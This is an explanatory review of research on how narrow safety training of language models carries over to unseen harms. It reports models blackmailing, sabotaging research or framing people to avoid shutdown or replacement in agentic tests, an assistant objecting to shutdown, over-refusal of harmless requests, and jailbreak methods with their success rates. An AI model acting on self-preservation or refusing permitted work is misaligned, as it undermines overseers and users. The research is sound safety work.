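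Researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data, so we can't tell from the results which is right. But several findings count against a simple version in which every model has one good and one bad character. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that 13 OpenAI models' scores on 33 alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, at 0.107 on average. And models taught to refuse harmful text by text-only training still answered harmful questions about images, which a model with a single good character should have refused. Transfer between harms probably depends partly on a shared disposition and partly on how closely the new case resembles the training data.

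### Were the missing harms really missing?

Pretraining seems to be part of how the transfer works, rather than an alternative explanation for it. Mistral 7B had almost certainly seen text about chemical weapons in pretraining, including plenty that condemned them. That knowledge did not lead it to refuse until it had trained on harassment. The helpful-only model had the same pretraining and still gave harmful answers to 97.6% of the chemical and biological requests. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mainly teaches a model how to respond to harms it already recognizes.

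This makes the results less reassuring for harms that people have rarely written about, such as new ways for an AI agent to evade oversight. A stricter test would apply narrow safety training to a model whose pretraining data also lacked the held-out harm, which none of these experiments did. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because a model with no information about a harm can't help with it and may seem safe for that reason alone.

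Overlap between the trained and tested harms is harder to rule out. Screening the prompts by subject removes direct examples, but the model may not categorize harms the way people do. Requests for help with harassment and with poisons share few words, yet both are usually short questions that show an obvious wish to hurt someone. A model could learn to decline questions like these and do well on HarmBench, but still fail when the harm has no hostile wording, such as when a user asks an agent to "free up Tuesday" and it forges a dentist's note.

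Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may share deeper features with the traits they trained. For example, a test of cheating in code and a conversation about medical evidence may both depend on honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that alignment depends on a fairly small number of broad tendencies. Such overlap helps developers because it allows training on one harm to protect against another, but it is hard to know in advance which harms overlap. The harassment models did much worse on chemical harm than the illegal-acts models, so a developer who had tested only the illegal-acts models would have been far too confident in this protection.

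The amount of data also limits the conclusions. Each narrow model trained on 500 examples of one harm, three times over. That shows how well plentiful examples of a common harm can protect against a missing one, but a developer with a single example of a rare harm can't expect it to protect as broadly. Still, a real safety dataset contains thousands of common examples alongside its rare ones, so a developer would rely on protection spreading from common harms to rare ones. The results suggest that this protection is real but incomplete, as does Kumar and colleagues' comparison of rare and common harms.

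A small change to Del Pinal and colleagues' set-up could also show how much a few examples of the missing harm would add. A researcher could replace one, then five, then 25 of the 500 harassment examples with chemical or biological ones and measure how quickly the remaining gap closes on new requests. If one or two examples closed most of it, the model would have needed very little new data to apply what it had already learned. If the gap closed only for requests similar to the added examples, the model would have learned little more than those cases.

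## Which kinds of training example carry over to new cases?

Two safety datasets with the same number of examples of the same harms can still teach a model different things if, for example, one shows only the right action and the other also gives the reasons for it. Del Pinal and colleagues found that narrow safety training significantly improved a model's safety on kinds of harm left out of the data, but the size of such gains may depend on what the examples contain. Researchers who compare kinds of example have mostly used hundreds or thousands of them and tested models in situations missing from the data. Their results can show which kinds generalize, but not how much a model learns from a single example.

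### Practice on the test, or advice about dilemmas

The most detailed comparison is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's attempt to fix Claude 4's failures as an agent. The paper used three fictional tests in which a model can protect its goals by doing something unethical. In one, the model learns from emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In another it could sabotage research, and in the third it could frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

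The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote the scenarios and the answers, and the researchers kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This training lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then had Claude write new answers under instructions to do things like think carefully about its role and value honesty, and removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, Claude took the same actions as before but discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on the best set cut harmful actions to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

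One likely reason is that the plain answers fit too many of the rules a model could learn from them. An assistant that keeps working and ignores the chance to blackmail someone may be honest, or it may not have noticed the chance. An answer that explains why blackmail would be wrong shows that the assistant did notice.

The third dataset moved the dilemma from the model to the user. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and helps the architect think through the decision. In these conversations the model gives advice and never has to act on its own behalf.

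| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, plain answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the tests. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This second result matters more, because a model can do well on three tests by learning those tests.

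Most of the benefit came from the last step in writing the advice, where Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so conversations about dilemmas were almost useless unless the answers were good. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

The advice data were closer to the tests than they might seem. To produce them, the researchers first described the failure they wanted to fix and asked Claude for principles that applied to it. Many of the conversations concern breaking rules or avoiding oversight for a good cause, which is the same moral choice the tests present, although the data did not include the agent setting. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a lesson can carry over from one setting to another, but weaker evidence that it carries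 over to an unfamiliar kind of harm.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar effect in Gemini 3 Flash. After the team trained the model on single-turn advice conversations that showed chosen traits, it improved on all four safety tests, though some improvements were mild. Two of the tests involved tools, and three involved several turns.

The team also saw its model generalize a wrong rule. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each training example was reasonable. But nearly all the examples ended in a question to the user, and the model began asking for clarification even when someone asked "What is 1+1?"

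### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. On this account, the model treats the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story, and many stories about AI end badly. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in the research test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

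They tried to change these expectations with synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents. Some of the texts, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, often with narration explaining the character's decisions. In the best case, documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test and come from models built up from a base model, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above.

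The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents still cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the stories had to show healthy ways of handling emotions, as these did, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

A model trained on documents about a constitution could learn to recite it without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. The models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. This is evidence against pure recitation, but more training could have improved all three scores separately. The lower blackmail rate is better evidence of generalization, because the constitution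 does not directly mention the test scenarios.

Models can also learn about a behaviour without adopting it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits described in their training documents but did not reliably show them in conversation.

The Claude models had a related gap: they answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?" The difference remained after fine-tuning on high-quality answers and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had apparently learned a good deal about a character called Claude without fully taking on that character. If so, a safety lesson about Claude might not carry over when a prompt gives the model another name.

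### The same examples can teach different lessons

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li and colleagues showed this with a dataset of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from a taste for affordable things or for American things. The researchers trained one model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both models on the same cheese data. The first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

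Li and colleagues then applied the method to tests in which an agent discovers that its company may replace it. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and the fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools. Training on both reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced them nearly as much. A standard method that trains the model to reason about its rules left the rates at 48% and 14%.

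Without the documents, fine-tuning also took 10 to 60 times as many examples to reach a similar result. For Qwen3-32B, though, the documents' advantage disappeared with the largest datasets when the examples included written reasoning.

Li and colleagues found that models also misbehaved less when the training documents added either the reasons for each rule or more detailed subrules to a set of five bare rules. Giving reasons especially reduced one failure, in which models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

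A few contrary examples can undo this. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a game in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents favouring one of these motives and then on 8,192 examples in which both led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. In the reverse experiment, examples that favoured the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in a model trained on documents favouring profit.

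The other 8,028 fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 distinguished between them. A few examples can therefore have a large effect on how a model generalizes if they rule out an interpretation that the rest of the data allows. Rare safety examples could have a similar effect, but 164 examples that all support the same motive are very different from a single example. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation after its behaviour had changed, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the problem.

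Baines and colleagues also tested rules that were missing from the fine-tuning examples, which required only five of the seven rules in the charter. The documents covered all seven. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed someone applying these two rules with documents that only described them. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models followed the missing rules less often as fine-tuning continued. These were toy tasks, and the researchers mostly trained one model per condition, but the results suggest that documents teach a rule better when they show someone applying it than when they only describe it.

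Later training can also erase the effect of documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a model trained on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs that chose well did better on questions close to those accounts. On realistic chat tests, it mostly scored about the same as a model trained on accounts of AIs that chose badly, and on agent tests neither model differed clearly from one trained on no such documents.

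These results may not contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the same values. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. Documents seem to work best when later examples support them, and they give much less protection when later training is unrelated to safety or works against it.

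### Reasons, refusals and partial help

A developer can also keep the harmful requests in a dataset and change only the answers. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama 3.1 base models on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. They trained one set of models to refuse the harmful requests directly, and another to refuse only after reasoning step by step under written guidelines, which included an instruction to criticize the reasoning and score its safety. The researchers tested the models on plain requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

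| Test | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Published jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests framed as a cipher | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past-tense requests | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive requests | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

Both kinds of training worked on plain requests, so a test that used only those would have missed most of the difference between them. The training data didn't include the disguises, so the difference is good evidence that the reasoning carried over. Persuasion still worked on the reasoning models about 40% of the time.

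In a smaller experiment, training a model to reason without criticizing itself made little difference. It gave harmful answers to 30.0% of the published jailbreaks, compared with 31.5% for a model trained on plain refusals. Adding self-criticism cut the rate to 11.0%, though in one answer the model gave its own draft a safety score of zero and then helped anyway. The rate fell to 4.5% when the final decision in the training answers also had to be based on that score.

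Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal-trained models already had the knowledge they needed. They sampled many answers to each jailbreak and counted a failure only if every answer was harmful. With 64 answers, the smaller model's failure rate on past-tense requests fell from 50% to 20%. The test is generous because a model that refused at random one time in 20 would pass it 96% of the time.

A better argument comes from a test in which an attacker rewrites a request until the model complies. The reasoning-trained 8B model failed 68% of the time. When the researchers added a new guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt, its failure rate fell to 14%, while the refusal-trained model stayed at 96%. The reasoning-trained model could apply a guideline that was not in its training data. This suggests that its training carried over partly as a procedure it runs on each request,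 regardless of how closely the request resembles a training example.

*Refuse without Refusal* describes a smaller change that required no step-by-step reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones, varying whether the safety answers contained a stock refusal, a reason or both. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. The last column gives the range across two models and two tests.

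| Training answer | Harmless answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless answered, Mistral 7B | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 40% | 52% | 0–2% |
| Refusal only | 46% | 55% | 1–5% |
| Reason only | 65% | 76% | 2–6% |
| Reason in general terms | 63% | 75% | 2–4% |
| Reason specific to the request | 75% | 84% | 4–8% |

Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal. The reasons for refusing worked best when they named the harmful act, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior". A specific reason identifies which part of the request was the problem, so the model is less likely to connect refusal with the harmless parts. However, harmful answers also rose slightly, which could matter a great deal if those answers concern a grave harm.

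OpenAI went further with what it calls safe completions, answers that help as far as is safe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse, answered it in full when the wording was neutral but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. The new method scores the answer instead of asking the model to judge the user's intent. In reinforcement learning, the reward for answer *i* is

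$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a pupil asks for a forged dentist's note. A convincing forgery might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An offer to help write an honest letter to the school might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to look for useful help that stays within the rules.

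Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two versions of a model that were otherwise trained the same way. Human reviewers judged both versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's, and found its answer more helpful 53% of the time, compared with 30% for the refusal model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. On openly malicious requests about illicit acts, automatic graders found that it failed slightly more often, though its failures were probably milder.

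A model that judges its own output should be harder to fool with an innocent-sounding request, and the gains on ambiguous prompts support this. But every safety prompt in training came with a written policy for its category of harm, and the tests covered similar broad categories. The study therefore shows that the model handles unclear intent better, but not how it would treat a harm for which it had no policy.

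### What breadth and difficulty add

If a developer can use only a few hundred safety examples, one option is to spread them evenly over the kinds of harm. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general examples and a small number of safety examples. They scored the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

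| Safety examples | Random choice | Even across harms | Even across harms, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Sampling examples evenly rather than at random helped a little, and the benefit shrank as the dataset grew. The error ranges for the two methods overlap at all three dataset sizes. Adding 100 random examples to the first 150 lowered the score by 0.53, over three times as much as spreading the 150 evenly did.

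Pham and colleagues conclude that diverse categories are crucial for generalizing to unseen harmful inputs. They didn't hold out any category, so their results support this only for new prompts about familiar harms. The averages also can't show whether covering the categories evenly helped most with the rarest harms, where one would expect the benefit.

They also tried choosing the most typical examples of each harm. With 100 examples, this lowered the score to 1.52, compared with 1.84 for random choice, but with 1,000 it did slightly worse than random, at 0.60 compared with 0.57. That difference of 0.03 is too small to count as support for the long-tail theory, although the theory would predict a pattern like this, since models can learn the common cases from typical examples but need unusual ones to learn the rest.

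Another option is to choose examples that the model gets wrong. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models a set of harmful questions. They called a question easy if the model refused it and hard if the model gave an unsafe answer. They paired every question with the same refusal, so that only the questions differed, and added either easy or hard examples during further training. All three models gave fewer unsafe answers after training on the hard examples.

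The researchers then ranked examples by how far the model's own answer was from a refusal, measured in its internal activations. They added one safety example for every 100 ordinary ones while training Llama 3 8B on seven tasks. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers, which was 20.2% with no safety examples.

| Source of safety examples | Random choice | Even across harms, refusals only | Ranked by DataRx |
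|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| Aegis | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |

The quality of the source dataset mattered more than the method of choosing examples from it. Training on random examples from BeaverTails made the model much less safe than training on no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in that dataset. With the cleaner Aegis data, careful selection gained only about 3 percentage points over random selection. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

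A common request can be hard in this sense if its wording hides the harm, and pretraining may have covered the subject of a rare request well enough to make it easy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure rarity, so their results don't show that rare examples are especially valuable. The results fit the earlier argument that developers should concentrate on singletons the model would otherwise get wrong.

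Breadth can also mean variety in the setting. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary harmful chat requests for reinforcement learning and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and a user was always present, so the model got no practice as an independent agent. It still improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests than a model trained on the plain chats. The gain was small but statistically significant. The researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, so either could have caused the gain. The result suggests that some of Claude 4's failure came from learning to behave safely only when a prompt looked like a chat, and that a developer can partly fix this without collecting examples of new kinds of harm.

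### How far the findings reach

Many of these results depend on one company's methods. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two Claude models and Anthropic's own constitution, data and tests, and they warn that other developers may get different results. Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks on training with documents before it got a benefit, and its attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. Small choices in how researchers write and mix the data can apparently decide whether a method works, and published descriptions may leave out some of these choices.

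The tests also cover only a limited set of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored zero for misbehavior on the same tests, but Anthropic still can't rule out harmful actions in situations the tests don't cover.

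Nobody can fully explain why some examples carry over better than others. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why documents taught the constitution better than chats with the same content. They suspect that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

Similarity between the training examples and a new case may help predict whether training carries over, depending on how similarity is measured. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and tested each trained model on 66. They tried to predict which values would improve together. The similarity of the values' written descriptions barely predicted this, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's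 internal activations when it applied the values reached 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for this type of measure. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a matching pattern for narrow training that spreads bad behaviour, with less effect on prompts whose activations were further from the training data.

Activations therefore capture part of what makes two cases similar to a model, but they leave much of the variation unexplained. A developer could easily be wrong to assume that training examples about forgery will also protect against fraud because the two sound alike.

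## How many examples and how large a model does it take?

A model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a rare case, and it may need more examples, or more parameters, to generalize to new ones. In the example of the forged dentist's note, a model has learned the case when it reliably declines that request, and has generalized when it also declines to write a letter in the bus company's name. Most experiments on how many examples a model needs to learn a rare case use facts or artificial tasks instead of harms. Most experiments that vary the amount of safety data count the whole dataset, so they show little about how many examples a model needs for any one harm.

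### When a model learns a rare fact

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary web text and invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in sentences that varied each time it appeared. The researchers tested each model by giving it the start of such a sentence and checking whether it supplied the right detail.

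They first fixed the biographies' share of the data and varied the size of the model up to 410 million parameters. The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to over 60%, and this size was lower when the biographies made up more of the data. They then fixed the model size and varied the share. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies when these made up 30% of its data, but its accuracy was 80% when they made up 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same kind of jump.

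Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times. Repeating fewer facts more often worked better. Discarding 44% of the 1.28 million biographies and repeating the rest more often raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to about 40%, though it stayed near zero when the researchers discarded only 37.5%.

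Models showed the same pattern with a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points. They went abruptly from failing to succeeding. The questions used random coordinates, with about 100 million possible combinations, so the models had probably learned the procedure instead of memorizing answers.

### Why larger models learn rarer facts

Gu and colleagues explain these jumps by comparing a model to a knapsack with limited room. In their theory, a well-trained model uses its capacity for whatever reduces its loss most per unit of capacity.

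Web text contains some very common patterns and many rarer ones, so each unit of capacity used for it lowers the loss less than the one before. Suppose the loss on web text follows a power law, *C* + *A*/*M*^α, where *M* is the model's capacity and *α* is the scaling exponent. The next unit of capacity lowers that loss by *αA*/*M*^(α+1). The biographies all appear equally often, so each unit used for them lowers the loss by the same amount. That amount is proportional to how often each fact appears.

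While web text gives the larger return, the model does best to spend all its capacity there and learn no biographies. Once that return falls below the return on biographies, the next units all go to biographies, which is why accuracy jumps. Setting the two returns equal gives the threshold frequency, the lowest frequency at which the model learns a fact:

$$f_{\text{thres}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

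With a scaling exponent of 0.34, doubling the model's size lowers the threshold by a factor of 2^1.34, or about 2.5. If a fact had to make up one part in a million of the data for the smaller model to learn it, one part in 2.5 million would be enough for the larger one.

To test the prediction, Gu and colleagues sorted 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. The scaling exponent in their data was about 0.28, so the predicted threshold is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.28. They measured a power of 1.15, which means that doubling the model lowered the threshold by a factor of about 2.2. They also tested three families of open models on real facts, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency. Larger models had generally learned facts that were less popular, but the rate of improvement differed between families.

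The number of examples needed falls more slowly than the threshold frequency, because developers usually train larger models on more data. If the model and its training data both double in size, the threshold frequency falls by a factor of 2.5, but the number of examples needed falls by only about a fifth.

Biographies are an extreme case, since one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. Refusals have much more in common with each other. A rule that predicts the same refusal for many requests takes little capacity and lowers the loss on all of them, so the theory implies a much lower threshold for learning it. Safety examples also appear mostly in fine-tuning, where they don't compete directly with trillions of tokens of web text.

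The theory therefore applies better to what a model learns in pretraining about a rare harm. A small model may know too little about an obscure poison to recognize a request for it or to give useful instructions.

### Do models learn skills in order of frequency?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which the model has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently used ones first. In one version of the theory, each skill needs a threshold number of examples, *τ*. If the *k*-th most common skill appears in a share of examples proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), then a model trained on *D* examples learns about *n* skills, where

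$$n \;\propto\; \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

The model needs to see a skill *τ* times to learn it, so a skill that is half as common as another needs twice as much data. With *α* = 0.4, the model would learn roughly five times as many skills from ten times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, each of which required working out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and learned each one fairly suddenly. In real language models, however, predictions of most tokens improved gradually across several model sizes, perhaps because each prediction depends on many skills. The researchers call their evidence on language models tentative.

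*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) also reports that models learn rare tokens much later than frequent ones. Prerequisites affect the order too. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), models learn complex skills after the simpler ones they depend on, in an order that is consistent across models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

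If the number of examples needed depends on what a model can already do, a model that can already recognize a rare harm and decline other requests may need very few examples of that harm. It could need many more for an equally rare harm that requires it to notice something unfamiliar.

### From memorizing examples to learning the rule

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) varied model size and how often examples appeared in training, then tested for generalization. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test half only by learning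 the rule.

Larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks much better, and their accuracy rose on test examples as well as training examples. On the addition task, only larger models trained on more frequent examples moved past memorizing, improving suddenly on new examples late in training. This is good evidence that generalizing can take a larger model and more frequent examples than memorizing does.

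Huang and colleagues think small models fail because they forget rare examples before the next ones arrive. In one experiment, they delivered the same total number of comparison examples in bursts, and longer gaps between bursts led to worse results. They also compared the weight changes from ordinary text with those needed for the task. The two often interfered with each other in a model with 20 million parameters but were almost unrelated in one with a billion, so the larger model kept more of what it had learned until the next burst.

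On this account, memorization helps a model generalize, because the model has to retain several examples before it can learn what they have in common. This fits the long-tail theory, although in Feldman's theorem memorizing an example is useful in itself rather than as a step towards learning a rule.

The results are less informative about very rare cases, because even the lowest frequency tested was one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 examples over a full run. The tasks were also unlike anything in the pretraining text, so the models had little existing knowledge to build on. A safety example about a familiar harm should need far fewer repetitions. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a rare task may be cheaper than training a larger model. This is probably also true of a rare harm that developers have already identified.

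### What influence functions show about scale

Influence functions, which estimate a training text's effect on a model's answer without retraining, offer another way to study the second threshold. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define the influence of a training text *z* on some measured quantity *f* as

$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

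Here *f* is the log probability of an answer, and *L(z)* is the model's loss on the text. The gradient ∇*L(z)* determines how training on the text would change the weights, and ∇*f* shows which changes would make the answer more likely. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse reduces changes in sharply curved directions. Influence is high when the resulting change in the weights would make the answer more likely. An influence of 1 means adding another copy of the text would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

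Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In the smaller model, these texts shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report about whether a government had the right to "continue existing". In the larger model, the top texts shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme of wanting to survive. They included a science-fiction scene about a spaceship's computer that seems lonely and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

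The influence was also spread over many texts. No text reached an influence of 1 in any of the eight cases the researchers plotted for the larger model, which suggests that the model had not simply memorized its answers from a few documents. But influence fell almost to zero when a text gave the key phrases in the opposite order, so the models' generalization still had surprising limits.

If larger models respond more to themes than to shared words, an example about a forged dentist's note should affect a wider range of requests in a larger model. Grosse and colleagues did not test this. They judged the shift from words to themes mostly by reading influential texts for selected answers, and they searched only part of the pretraining data. They also computed influence on pretrained models, so their results don't cover examples used in safety training, even though a fine-tuned assistant had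 written many of the answers.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) used a different method and also found that shared words explain much of the influence in small models, which supports only the small-model half of the comparison. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studied grammar in a model with 67 million parameters, notes that its results might change with model size. It also warns that influence functions may miss groups of interchangeable texts, which could be a problem for a dataset full of near-identical refusals.

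Researchers have also begun to check whether influence functions find the right texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then looked at cases that only the model trained on those sentences got right. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and many of the others mentioned only one.

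Those other sentences may still have helped the model, so the method may have worked despite its low score. This ambiguity can make a list of influential texts hard to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. The shift from words to themes remains plausible, but nobody seems to have confirmed it by retraining large models without the texts ranked as influential.

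### Larger models may spread bad lessons further

Emergent misalignment offers some independent evidence that size affects how broadly models generalize from narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code. Larger models became more misaligned on other subjects, while the smallest barely changed, and the correlation between size and the increase in misalignment was 0.67.

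The trend depended mostly on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and one 20-billion-parameter model became better aligned. The models also came from different developers, so they differed in more than size. The paper cites a more convincing comparison within one model family. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

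Like the earlier experiments on emergent misalignment, these used many bad examples rather than a single one. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but the most influential examples differ across model families and sizes. A developer who uses a small model to find the riskiest examples could therefore miss some that have more influence on a large one.

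### How much safety data is enough?

A few hundred safety examples can make a model that has had no safety training much less harmful. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Even 100 safety examples made the answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results. The researchers don't know whether the number needed changes with model size.

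More safety data also made the model too cautious. With 2,000 examples, it was overly cautious in response to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Its general abilities did not get noticeably worse. Bianchi and colleagues point out that Llama 2's developers had similarly found that, with enough data on helpfulness, adding safety data did not significantly affect the model's helpfulness. A general measure of helpfulness can miss over-refusal if it includes few requests that look dangerous.

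The form of the examples also mattered. Some models were trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. The models trained on questions followed harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Training on a few hundred examples therefore generalized to new requests, but less well to requests in another form. Adding more questions might not fix this, because the limit comes from how narrow the data is.

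*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a similar levelling off with a later model, a version of Llama 3.1.

| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
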